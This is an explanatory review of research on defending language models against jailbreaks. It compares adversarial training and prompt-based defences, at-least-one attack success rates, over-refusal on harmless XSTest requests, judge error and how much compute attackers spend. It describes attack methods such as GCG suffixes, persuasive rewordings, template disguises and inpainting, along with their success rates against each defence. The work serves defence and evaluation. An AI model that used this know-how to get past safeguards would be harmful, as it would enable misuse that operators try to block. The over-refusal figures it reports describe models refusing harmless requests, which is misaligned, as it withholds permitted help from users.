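Repeated runs would be especially useful for text. ELLE's average of 32.5% has a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, so at least one run probably collapsed, a known risk of single-step training on images. Xhonneux and colleagues' one-step CAPO result comes from a single model, so we can infer little from it about how often a chat model would collapse.

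## Worst-case robustness across many attacks

R2D2, CAT and LAT each do well against some attacks and badly against others, so their ranking depends on which attacks are tested. A real attacker can try several attacks and needs only one to work. *MixAT* therefore measures the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeds. On Zephyr-7B, that share is 77.5% for R2D2, 70% for CAT and 15% for the paper's own method, also called MixAT.

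### The at-least-one rate

Let $s_{ia}$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 if it fails. For $n$ requests, the at-least-one attack success rate is

$$\text{ALO}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a s_{ia}$$

Here is a made-up example with five requests and three attacks:

| Request | Suffix | Rewording | Role-play | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | – | – | success |
| 2 | – | success | – | success |
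| 3 | – | success | – | success |
| 4 | – | – | success | success |
| 5 | – | – | – | – |
| Rate | 20% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

No single attack succeeds on more than 40% of requests, but at least one attack succeeds on 80% of them. This at-least-one rate always lies between the highest individual rate and the sum of all the individual rates, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same requests. Adding an attack can raise the rate but never lower it, so two papers' rates are comparable only if both papers ran the same attacks.

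### Perturbing reworded requests

CAT perturbs the embeddings of a plain harmful request. MixAT often rewords the request first, using PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), in which a language model rewrites a request with one of 40 persuasion strategies. If $\mathcal R(x)$ is the set of rewordings of request $x$, MixAT trains on points from

$$\{x'+\delta:\; x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\}$$

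For each training batch, MixAT uses reworded requests with probability 0.5 and plain ones otherwise. It then takes ten gradient steps in embedding space to make the harmful reply more probable, and updates the model with the usual three-term loss. A rewording can move a request much further than the small bound $\epsilon$ allows, so the gradient search covers regions that CAT never reaches.

The paper also tests two simpler versions. One trains on rewordings alone. The other, DualAT, trains on rewordings in some batches and perturbed plain requests in the rest, but never perturbs a rewording.

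### Optimising a protective prompt

PAT and RPO leave the model's weights unchanged and optimise a short string that the developer adds to every request. Like adversarial training, they alternate between attack and defence.

PAT, from Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, produces a 15-token prefix. In each of 100 rounds, it first changes a 20-token attack suffix to make harmful replies to 25 requests more probable. It then changes the prefix to lower

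$$\alpha L_{\text{helpful}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{refusal}}$$

$L_{\text{refusal}}$ is the loss for refusing the attacked requests, and $L_{\text{helpful}}$ is the loss for answering ordinary questions normally. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the model more robust and less useful. Both updates use GCG's method of testing token swaps.

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) presents RPO, which trains a 20-token suffix against GCG, PAIR and human-written jailbreaks. Every 50 steps, RPO picks the attack on each request that works best against the current suffix. It then swaps tokens in the suffix to make a refusal more probable. Its objective has no term for ordinary requests.

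### Results on Zephyr-7B and Llama3-8B

The at-least-one column also covers plain requests and two more automated attacks, TAP and AutoDAN. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless XSTest requests that the model answered. An overcautious model might misclassify these requests as harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Zephyr-7B | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | At least one | Harmless answered |
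|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT, released | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| CAT, retrained | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Rewordings only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
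| MixAT with GCG | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

R2D2 stops every GCG suffix, the attack it trained on, but lets through 65% of the persuasive rewordings. Training only on rewordings leaves a model vulnerable to GCG suffixes instead. Against CAT, at least one attack succeeds on 70% of requests. CAT's individual rates would imply about 83% if the attacks succeeded independently, but they often succeed on the same requests.

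| Llama3-8B | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | At least one | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| CAT, retrained | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| LAT, released | 22.5 | 20.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| LAT, retrained | 30.0 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| RPO, released | 35.0 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 100 | 100 | 97.6 |
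| PAT, released | 42.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 60.0 | 72.5 | 72.0 |
| PAT, retrained | 37.5 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 72.5 | 82.5 | 79.2 |
| MixAT | 0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 15.0 | 47.6 |

MixAT's at-least-one rate is 25% on Llama3-8B and 52.5% on Mistral-7B, so the figure of below 20% in the paper's abstract is too optimistic. The rate is 7.5% on the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

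With RPO, Llama3-8B fails on every request, compared with 90% of requests without a defence. Zhou and colleagues reported a 0% success rate for GCG against RPO on all six models they tested. But on Llama-2-7B, the model they optimised the suffix for, GCG succeeded only 2% of the time without a defence. In their tests on a wider range of attacks, RPO only reduced the average success rate from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna-13B and from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4. *MixAT* used the released suffix instead of optimising a new one for Llama3-8B. That suffix may have lost some of its effect because Llama 3 splits text into tokens differently from Llama 2. The *MixAT* result is therefore weak evidence about how well RPO could protect Llama3-8B with a suffix optimised for it.

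PAT's results are easier to reconcile. Mo and colleagues reduced average attack success on Vicuna-7B from 70.8% to 1.8%, but only for attackers who did not know the prefix. When attackers could optimise against the prefix, success rates ranged from 18% to 37%. In *MixAT*, the success rates of GCG and PAIR against PAT on Llama3-8B are in or near that range, which suggests that these attacks also ran against the protected model.

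### Training time and the number of updates

*MixAT* estimates these costs for one training run:

| | Updates | Zephyr-7B | Cost | Llama3-8B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,000 | 16 h on 8 A100s | $192.0 | – | – |
| CAT | 760 | 6 h 40 min on 2 A100s | $20.0 | 7 h 10 min on 3 A100s | $32.3 |
| LAT | 100 | 1 h 40 min on 1 H200 | $8.3 | 1 h 25 min on 1 H200 | $7.1 |
| MixAT | 300 | 4 h on 2 A100s | $11.2 | 4 h 50 min on 3 A100s | $21.9 |
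| MixAT | 300 | 2 h 5 min on 1 H200 | $10.6 | 1 h 40 min on 1 H200 | $8.3 |
| MixAT with GCG | 300 | 16 h on 1 H200 | $80.2 | 12 h 50 min on 1 H200 | $64.2 |

MixAT takes less time to train than CAT only because it makes fewer updates. On Zephyr, one update takes about 48 seconds with MixAT and 32 with CAT. The shorter schedule doesn't explain MixAT's robustness, because CAT trained on that schedule had an at-least-one rate of 75%.

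Adding GCG suffixes to 10% of the training mix makes training almost eight times as long. On Zephyr, it lowers the at-least-one rate from 15% to 7.5%, a difference of three requests.

These times apply only to one set-up. Fu and Wang trained models of similar size with CAT in 13 to 16 minutes, so combining their times with those in *MixAT* in one table would be meaningless. The cost table leaves out RPO and PAT. Zhou and colleagues report that optimising an RPO suffix takes a few hours. Once optimised, RPO adds only 20 tokens to each query and PAT adds only 15.

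### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an at-least-one rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of over-refusal. R2D2 answers only 33.6% of the harmless XSTest requests. On the 40 simple harmless prompts that Xhonneux and colleagues used, R2D2 answers 30% and MixAT answers 97.5%. On Zephyr, MixAT is therefore better than R2D2 on both the at-least-one rate and over-refusal.

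On Llama3-8B, MixAT answers 40.0% of the XSTest requests, compared with 63.6% for the released LAT model. A developer could reasonably prefer LAT for this reason, even though MixAT's at-least-one rate is 15 points lower. MixAT also lowers Llama3's conversation score on MT-Bench from 73.3% to 55.6%. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, falls only from 60.8% to 59.1%, so exam scores don't reflect most of the damage.

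Fu and Wang found an even larger loss with CAT. Their judge preferred Mistral-7B's answers to those of an older reference model 91% of the time before training and 16% afterwards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell only from 91% to 77%.

MixAT's XSTest score varies widely with the random seed. Three Zephyr models trained with different seeds answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the requests, and the main results use the middle one. This range of more than 25 points is larger than the gap between MixAT and CAT. When *MixAT* perturbed rewordings in every batch instead of half of them, the model answered 93.6% and had an at-least-one rate of 12.5%, both better than the default. With only one model per setting, this improvement could easily be due to chance.

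A fairer comparison would tune each method to the same over-refusal rate before measuring robustness. *MixAT* describes a simple way to do this. The method trains only adapters, and multiplying them by a factor between 0 and 1 weakens the defence without retraining. On Zephyr, factors between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness.

### What forty requests can show

All the attack rates above are multiples of 2.5% because the main tests used 40 requests from HarmBench, the first 40 in its test set that do not ask for copyrighted text. MixAT's 15% on Zephyr therefore means six requests. For a measured rate $\hat p$ on $n$ requests, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval, with $z=1.96$, of

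$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.15$ and $n=40$, the interval is 0.181 ± 0.110, or about 7% to 29%. CAT's 70% has an interval of 55% to 82%, so the difference between the two is clear. On Llama3-8B, the intervals for MixAT (14% to 40%) and the released LAT model (26% to 55%) overlap, so their order is uncertain. Both models faced the same requests, so it would help to know how many attacks succeeded against only one of them, but the paper gives only totals. Even a rate of 0% on 40 requests is compatible with a true rate of almost 9%.

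The interval doesn't account for randomness in the attacks. When the researchers generated five of the attacks three times, the at-least-one rate for the released CAT model was 70%, 40% and 55%. PAIR alone succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests. The main table uses the first run, which was CAT's worst. MixAT's rates were 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%, so CAT's rate in its best run was still more than twice MixAT's in its worst.

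A larger test on 240 HarmBench requests, which left out GCG and human-written jailbreaks, supports the same conclusion. At least one attack succeeded on 56.2% of the requests against CAT and 6.7% against MixAT.

The choice of requests matters more for R2D2. When 40 harmful requests from XSTest replaced those from HarmBench, PAIR's success rate against it rose from 7.5% to 87.5%. In this comparison, which used fewer attacks, R2D2 and the released CAT model both had a worst-case success rate of 70% on HarmBench. On XSTest, the rate was 95% for R2D2 and 35% for CAT. *MixAT* describes the trends on the two sets as similar, which is true of the MixAT method but not of these baselines.

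### Released and retrained baselines

Researchers can test a baseline by downloading the model its developers released or by training a new one with their code. For LAT on Llama3-8B, the released model has an at-least-one rate of 40% and the retrained one 67.5%. *MixAT* reports that the public code did not reproduce the released model's robustness. The retrained model also answers 84.4% of harmless requests, compared with 63.6% for the released one, so retraining may have produced a different balance between robustness and usefulness.

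No released LAT model was available for Zephyr. One retrained version had an at-least-one rate of 97.5%, and another scored 22.9% on MMLU, slightly below random guessing. These results show that LAT was hard to tune on Zephyr, but they are weak evidence of how well it works when properly tuned.

Reporting results for both a released model and a retrained one is better than choosing between them, since neither is always fairer. A released model shows what its developers achieved, perhaps after much more tuning, while retraining allows the same data and hardware for every method. If a paper can test only one, the released model is safer where it exists for the same base model, because it at least rules out mistakes in retraining.

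### Judges and settings

*MixAT* lists the HarmBench classifier among its models and probably used it to judge replies. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked that classifier on 596 replies with human labels. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that were really harmful, was 83.5%, and its recall, the share of harmful replies that it flagged, was 97.4%. Three general chat models used as judges had recalls from 6% to 65%. The success rate that a judge reports is

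$$\text{reported rate}=\text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

If the true attack success rate is 30%, the classifier would measure it as 35%, whereas the chat model with the lowest recall would measure it as about 2%.

The at-least-one rate is especially sensitive to false alarms, because a single one counts the whole request as lost. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies and each request faces seven independent attacks, a perfectly safe model scores 13%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in best-of-N, an attack that can sample thousands of replies. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. Agreement among judges is a poor substitute, because nearly all of them sometimes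 agreed on the wrong verdict.

Other settings also changed the results in *MixAT*:

- **Chat template.** This is the formatting that marks the user's and the model's turns. Without it, R2D2 matches undefended Zephyr on MMLU (56.1% against 56.2%). With it, R2D2 scores 47.8% and the undefended model 55.6%.
- **Temperature.** At higher temperatures a model chooses its words more randomly. The average success rate of GCG against MixAT hardly changed, but at least one harmful reply in ten became more likely. An attacker who can resend a prompt benefits from this, and a test with one reply per prompt misses it.
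- **Numerical precision.** The main tests stored weights at 4 bits. Without this compression in training or testing, the at-least-one rate on Zephyr rose from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT and from 67.5% to 90% for CAT.

### MixAT and CAT as baselines in 2026

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, added an attack called inpainting. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, to generate natural-sounding prompts that might have led to a given harmful reply. Their defence, DAT, trains on such prompts and perturbs their embeddings as CAT does. They tested 100 harmful requests on Llama3-8B:

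| | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain, repeated | Inpainting | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

MixAT with GCG had an at-least-one rate of 15% in its own paper but 77% here, almost entirely because of one new attack, inpainting. Without inpainting, its rate would be between 4% and 10%, and DAT's between 8% and 18%. DAT's lead therefore depends on the attack that generated its training prompts, much as R2D2 does best against GCG. The other methods are still vulnerable to inpainting, unless the judge was badly wrong.

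To make the comparison fairer, Hu and colleagues gave all the trained models the same number of updates. They tuned the settings on CAT and reused them for DAT, which if anything favours CAT. DAT, CAT and MixAT with GCG all answered about 46% of harmless XSTest requests. However, undefended Llama3-8B answered only 66.0% in this test, compared with 98.0% in *MixAT*, so XSTest scores from the two papers are not comparable.

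Average robustness over attacks gives a very different impression from worst-case robustness. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes WARDEN, which weights each training example in proportion to $e^{L_i/\tau}$, where $L_i$ is its loss, so examples with a higher loss get more weight. For two examples with losses of 3 and 1, the weights are 88% and 12% with $\tau=1$, and 55% and 45% with $\tau=10$.

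Zhang and colleagues report the average success rate over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. For the released CAT version of Zephyr, the average is 5%. The figures in *MixAT* for the same model and attacks average 3.75%, so the two papers roughly agree. The at-least-one rate of 70% comes mostly from PAP, TAP and PAIR, which Zhang and colleagues leave out. Adding WARDEN to MixAT lowered the average from 1.25% to 0%, but MixAT alone left little room for improvement. On Llama3-8B, one version of CAT with WARDEN also reached 0%, but the share of simple harmless questions it answered fell from 100% to 65%.

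Fu and Wang averaged over repeated attempts instead. They tried each attack prompt five times, and PAIR succeeded in 12.2% of attempts against Mistral-7B trained with CAT. An attacker with five attempts per request would break about 12% of requests if the same ones succeeded every time, but 48% if every request were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent.

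## Measuring how much the attacker must spend

Resending a prompt five times takes far less computation than running five steps of a gradient-based search, but a success rate after five attempts doesn't reflect this difference. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how many FLOPs an attacker uses before half of the attacks succeed. By this measure, a larger model can take 20 times as much compute to attack as a smaller one with one method, but less than three times as much with another.

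### What a single step takes

The estimate uses the same approximation as for training, about $2NL$ FLOPs for a forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters over $L$ tokens. A 250-token reply from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 trillion FLOPs.

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three attacks. The template attack wraps the request in one of eight ready-made disguises, chosen at random for each attempt, so the target only has to reply. PAIR also needs a rewrite from a 7-billion-parameter attacker model. GCG computes a gradient and tests 128 candidate suffixes at every step before the target replies:

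$$c_{\text{GCG}}=(128+3)\cdot 2NL_{\text{opt}}+2NL_{\text{reply}}+c_{\text{judge}}$$

$L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request plus the suffix. The 3 stands for the gradient, which counts as two forward passes plus a 50% allowance for GCG's work on token swaps. If $L_{\text{opt}}$ is 100 tokens, the search takes about 183 trillion FLOPs. Including the reply, a GCG step takes 187 trillion, or 53 times as many as a template step.

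The last term is for a judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that reads each reply and ends the attack when it finds a success. Each judgement uses about 2,000 tokens and adds 32 trillion FLOPs, which reduces the ratio between the two attacks from 53 to about 6. Including this term is debatable, because an attacker who reads the replies personally doesn't need a judge.

### A risk-compute curve by hand

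Let $t_i$ be the step at which the attack on request $i$ first succeeds, or the last step if it never does. If the attacker may take up to $\lambda$ steps on each of $n$ requests, at $c$ FLOPs per step, the average compute per request is

$$\bar C(\lambda)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c\cdot\min(\lambda,t_i)$$

The risk $R(\lambda)$ is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by $\lambda$. The risk-compute curve plots risk against average compute. Compute to 50% risk is the average compute at the first $\lambda$ for which $R(\lambda)$ is at least 50%.

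In this made-up example with ten requests, a gradient step takes 200 trillion FLOPs and a template step takes 4 trillion:

| Steps allowed | Gradient attack, risk | Average compute (trillion FLOPs) | Template attack, risk | Average compute (trillion FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 200 | 10% | 4 |
| 2 | 40% | 360 | 20% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 50% | 480 | 30% | 10.8 |
| 4 | 60% | 580 | 40% | 13.6 |
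| 5 | 60% | 660 | 50% | 16 |

In the second row, the gradient attack takes a first step on all ten requests and a second step on the eight that remain, which averages 1.8 steps, or 360 trillion FLOPs, per request. The gradient attack has the higher success rate at every number of steps, but it needs 480 trillion FLOPs to reach 50% risk, while the template attack needs 16 trillion.

Dividing average compute by risk gives the compute per successful attack, here 960 and 32 trillion FLOPs at the 50% mark. The same division gives a rough estimate of how much more compute an attacker needs when a defence lowers the success rate. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason about the whole conversation before each reply. This lowered the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the strongest of six baseline defences.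 If every attack used the same compute, then relative to the undefended model, a success would take 5.2 times as much compute against the trained model and 2.4 times as much against the strongest baseline. The true multiples are probably higher because failed attacks tend to run longer.

### Model size and safety training

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each attack on 200 HarmBench requests with ten random seeds. The table gives compute to 50% risk in trillions of FLOPs, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. The last row shows a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained further for safety with reinforcement learning.

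| | GCG | PAIR | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B, safety-trained | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The compute needed to reach 50% risk rises 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for the template attack from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest. Much of the 20-fold rise probably comes from model size. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so an attack with the same number of steps takes about 15 times as much compute. The operator's compute for each ordinary reply rises in the same proportion. GCG's success rate after ten steps falls from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, which is better evidence that the larger model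 resists the attack.

The judge probably makes the template attack's increase look smaller than it is, because judging a reply takes the same compute whatever the size of the target. But the published totals are hard to reconcile with the formula, by which a single judgement should take about 32 trillion FLOPs. The published total for the whole template attack on the smallest model is 8.2 trillion. Ehghaghi and colleagues may have used shorter judge inputs for the totals, so ratios within a column are safer than the absolute numbers.

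Safety training raised the compute needed to attack Qwen3-4B by about 40% with PAIR and slightly with the template attack, but made the model much easier to attack with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the safety training used attacks in natural language, which look nothing like GCG suffixes. That would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. The pattern was the same on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests that partly overlaps with HarmBench. Protection also varied by subject. For the safety-trained model, compute to 50% risk under the template attack differed about fivefold between harassment and cybercrime.

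Later training can undo some of the protection from earlier training. Tulu 3, a family of open models, includes a checkpoint from each training stage. The template attack needed 52.4 trillion FLOPs after fine-tuning on example answers, 40.9 trillion after training on preferences between answers, and 25.7 trillion after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A developer who measures a defence before the last training stage may therefore overestimate how robust the released model will be.

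### The ten-step limit

No attack in these tests ran for more than ten steps. Ten steps test 1,280 candidates, while the usual 500-step GCG run tests 256,000. Against a 7-billion-parameter model, the search in a full run would take about 200 times as much compute.

"Not reached" therefore means only that GCG did not reach 50% within ten steps. A GCG run over all 200 requests took three to ten GPU-hours, or one to three minutes per request. Qwen3-4B might have reached 50% risk a few minutes later, and its apparent advantage over the safety-trained version might have shrunk or disappeared.

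Attackers can also save compute by optimising a suffix on a small model and using it against a larger one. Suffixes optimised on Qwen2.5-0.5B succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B and on 6% in the JailbreakBench test. The success rate soon levelled off, so ten steps may have been enough to show the limits of this shortcut.

The study also includes no adversarially trained model such as CAT or LAT, and no perplexity filter, paraphraser or SmoothLLM. Its results so far therefore don't show whether adversarial training increases the compute an attacker needs more than a simpler defence does, which is the comparison that matters most here. Researchers could use the same method to draw risk-compute curves for all of these defences.

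### Counting FLOPs or counting calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) argues against combining all of an attacker's effort into a single FLOP count. Only the provider knows how many FLOPs a closed model uses. The provider may also notice calls to the target and suspend the attacker's account, which is not a risk when attackers call their own model. The paper instead counts calls to the target and reports calls to the attacker's model separately.

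The ranking of attacks still depends on the budget. TAP, much like PAIR, uses a second model to revise the request. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N. Within 100 calls, best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. Two defences, one tested at each budget, would therefore face different strongest attacks.

FLOPs are the better measure for an attacker who has an open model's weights, because they can make unlimited calls and are limited only by compute. The number of calls probably matters more for an attacker using a closed service.

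*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and effort in a single score. An attack that succeeds after $K$ of at most $N$ additional steps scores $1-c(K/N)^2$, or zero if that is negative, and a failed attack scores zero. With $c=0.5$, an immediate success scores 1, a success halfway through the budget scores 0.875, and one on the last step scores 0.5. The score is convenient for ranking models, but it depends on the choice of the penalty $c$. It can also hide differences between models. With $c=0.5$, a model on which half of attacks succeed immediately and the rest fail gets the same average score as one on which every attack succeeds on the last step. A full curve of attack success rate against the number of steps would distinguish the two.

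All these measures leave out work done before the attack starts. Boreiko and colleagues note that a list of ready-made jailbreaks from the internet would count as zero FLOPs, and that some automated attacks also start from prompts people wrote in advance. The measures also leave out the effort of inventing the template attack's eight disguises.

### When both sides spend more

A risk-compute curve describes a fixed model. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied what happens when the defender also puts more compute into adversarial training. They mainly used classifiers, so they could check attack success without a judge. The classifiers came from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion, but only up to 7 billion for adversarial training).

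The six classification tasks were detecting spam, classifying IMDB reviews, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two conversations, and two constructed tasks, one comparing passwords and the other comparing word lengths. The attacks were GCG, random suffixes, and BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token without gradients.

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training texts, added the results to a growing pool and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. They raised the number of GCG steps per attack from 8 to 64 during training. They trained the largest models for five rounds and the smallest for up to 60, to keep total compute roughly similar.

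Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, its success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds reduced GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The first gains took little compute. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of Pythia's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterwards. The training used about as much compute as ten such attacks. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach a given level of robustness.

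To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute GCG needs for a 2% chance of success on a single text, and plotted it against the compute used for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope $s$ of the resulting line corresponds to

$$A\propto D^{\,s}$$

where $A$ is the attack compute and $D$ the training compute. All the slopes were below 1. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the training compute would raise the attacker's requirement by only 41%, and the defender would need four times as much training to double it. When both sides double their compute, the attacker gains.

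An earlier version of this result was more encouraging. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), one of the paper's co-authors, said that doubling the amount of adversarial training forced the attacker to use about twice as much compute, though defence still took orders of magnitude more compute than attack. But a developer trains the model once, and the attack figure is for a single text, so an attacker with thousands of texts could still use more compute than the developer.

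The attacker's advantage was smaller for larger models, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually disappear. They extrapolate from models with at most 12 billion parameters and assume that attacks stay similar to those in training. Training on GCG suffixes also protected models against BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attacker inserted the adversarial text near the end of the input instead of after it, large models kept most of their protection, while some small ones stopped improving. No model was reliably protected against text inserted at the beginning.

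A more efficient inner attack could give the defender a large head start, for example if training on an embedding attack, as in CAT, gave the same robustness as training on GCG with a hundredth of the compute. But with a slope below 1, the attacker would still catch up if both sides kept doubling their compute.

They tried only one simpler defence, a perplexity filter, on 21 texts attacked with BEAST. The attack raised the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in only two of the texts, so a filter using that measure would have missed most of these attacks. They did not measure how much more compute an attacker would need to get past a filter or paraphraser, a measurement that would have allowed these defences to be compared with adversarial training on the same axes.

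### Equal strength with different attacks

Testing with standard attacks can greatly overstate robustness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to overcome twelve published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. The twelve did not include R2D2, CAT, LAT or MixAT, so the result doesn't show how adversarial training with an inner attack compares with the other defences. Citing research on images, Nasr and colleagues argue that only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in the inner search.

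Adaptive attacks make defences hard to compare, because each defence faces a different attack. But using the same attack on every defence favours those that merely disrupt that attack, as temperature scaling did with TextFooler. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and warn that the success rates may not be comparable.

"Equal strength" is probably best defined as giving every attacker the same knowledge, access and budget but letting each choose any method. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) applies part of this rule. It restricts every attack to a single message to a black-box model and keeps each attack's query budget the same across defences. This makes the results easier to compare, but an attacker who has studied a particular defence could do better.

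Attacker skill is harder to equalise than compute. Researchers know their own defence best and could probably design the strongest attack on it, but they have more reason to look for weaknesses in rival defences. A baseline could therefore score worse simply because researchers tried harder to break it.

The unit of the budget can also favour one kind of defence. Suppose an attack needs 20 calls against an undefended model, the same number against SmoothLLM with ten copies, and 100 against an adversarially trained model:

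| Made-up example | Calls to succeed | Model runs per call | Total model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Adversarially trained | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Adversarial training makes the attack take five times as many calls, while SmoothLLM adds none. SmoothLLM looks twice as good as adversarial training if we count FLOPs instead, because each call runs the model on several copies of the prompt. Counting FLOPs is reasonable if attackers run the whole system on their own hardware, although they could then switch SmoothLLM off. On a hosted service, the provider supplies the extra computation, so it should not count as attacker spending unless the provider charges users for the copies.

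### Whether a higher price protects anyone

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is unattainable, so a defender should aim to make attacks too resource-intensive for realistic attackers. They borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where it means the effort needed to break a system. Jain and colleagues had made a similar argument when they proposed limiting the attacker's computation.

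Nasr and colleagues ask only whether a defence can be broken, and assume an attacker with plenty of compute. They accept that a system can be secure if breaking it takes more computation than anyone has, as in cryptography, but say that a defence a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours does not meet that standard. They also grant that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, so the two positions are largely compatible. A 20-fold increase in attack time from seconds to minutes deters almost nobody, while an increase from minutes to days could stop most casual misuse and still fail against a well-funded group.

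*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute could still break every leading model they tried. For some models, however, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, an increase that could matter in practice. The time also varied with the subject, from about 10 minutes for some harmful content to 5 hours for biological misuse.

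A long search protects a model more when the attacker has to repeat it. Large-scale misuse becomes very slow if every request needs its own seven-hour search. But if one search produces a prompt that works for most requests, the attacker can share that prompt with others, who can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

The research organisation FAR.AI measures this second kind of cost, and in July 2026 it published estimates for four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend, on average, to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least a set share of the requests in a subject area. The estimate depends on how common such jailbreaks are among the candidates, whether the attacker screens candidates on a few requests first or runs the full test on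 each, and the price of a query. A provider that halved its prices would therefore appear less secure even if its safeguards stayed the same.
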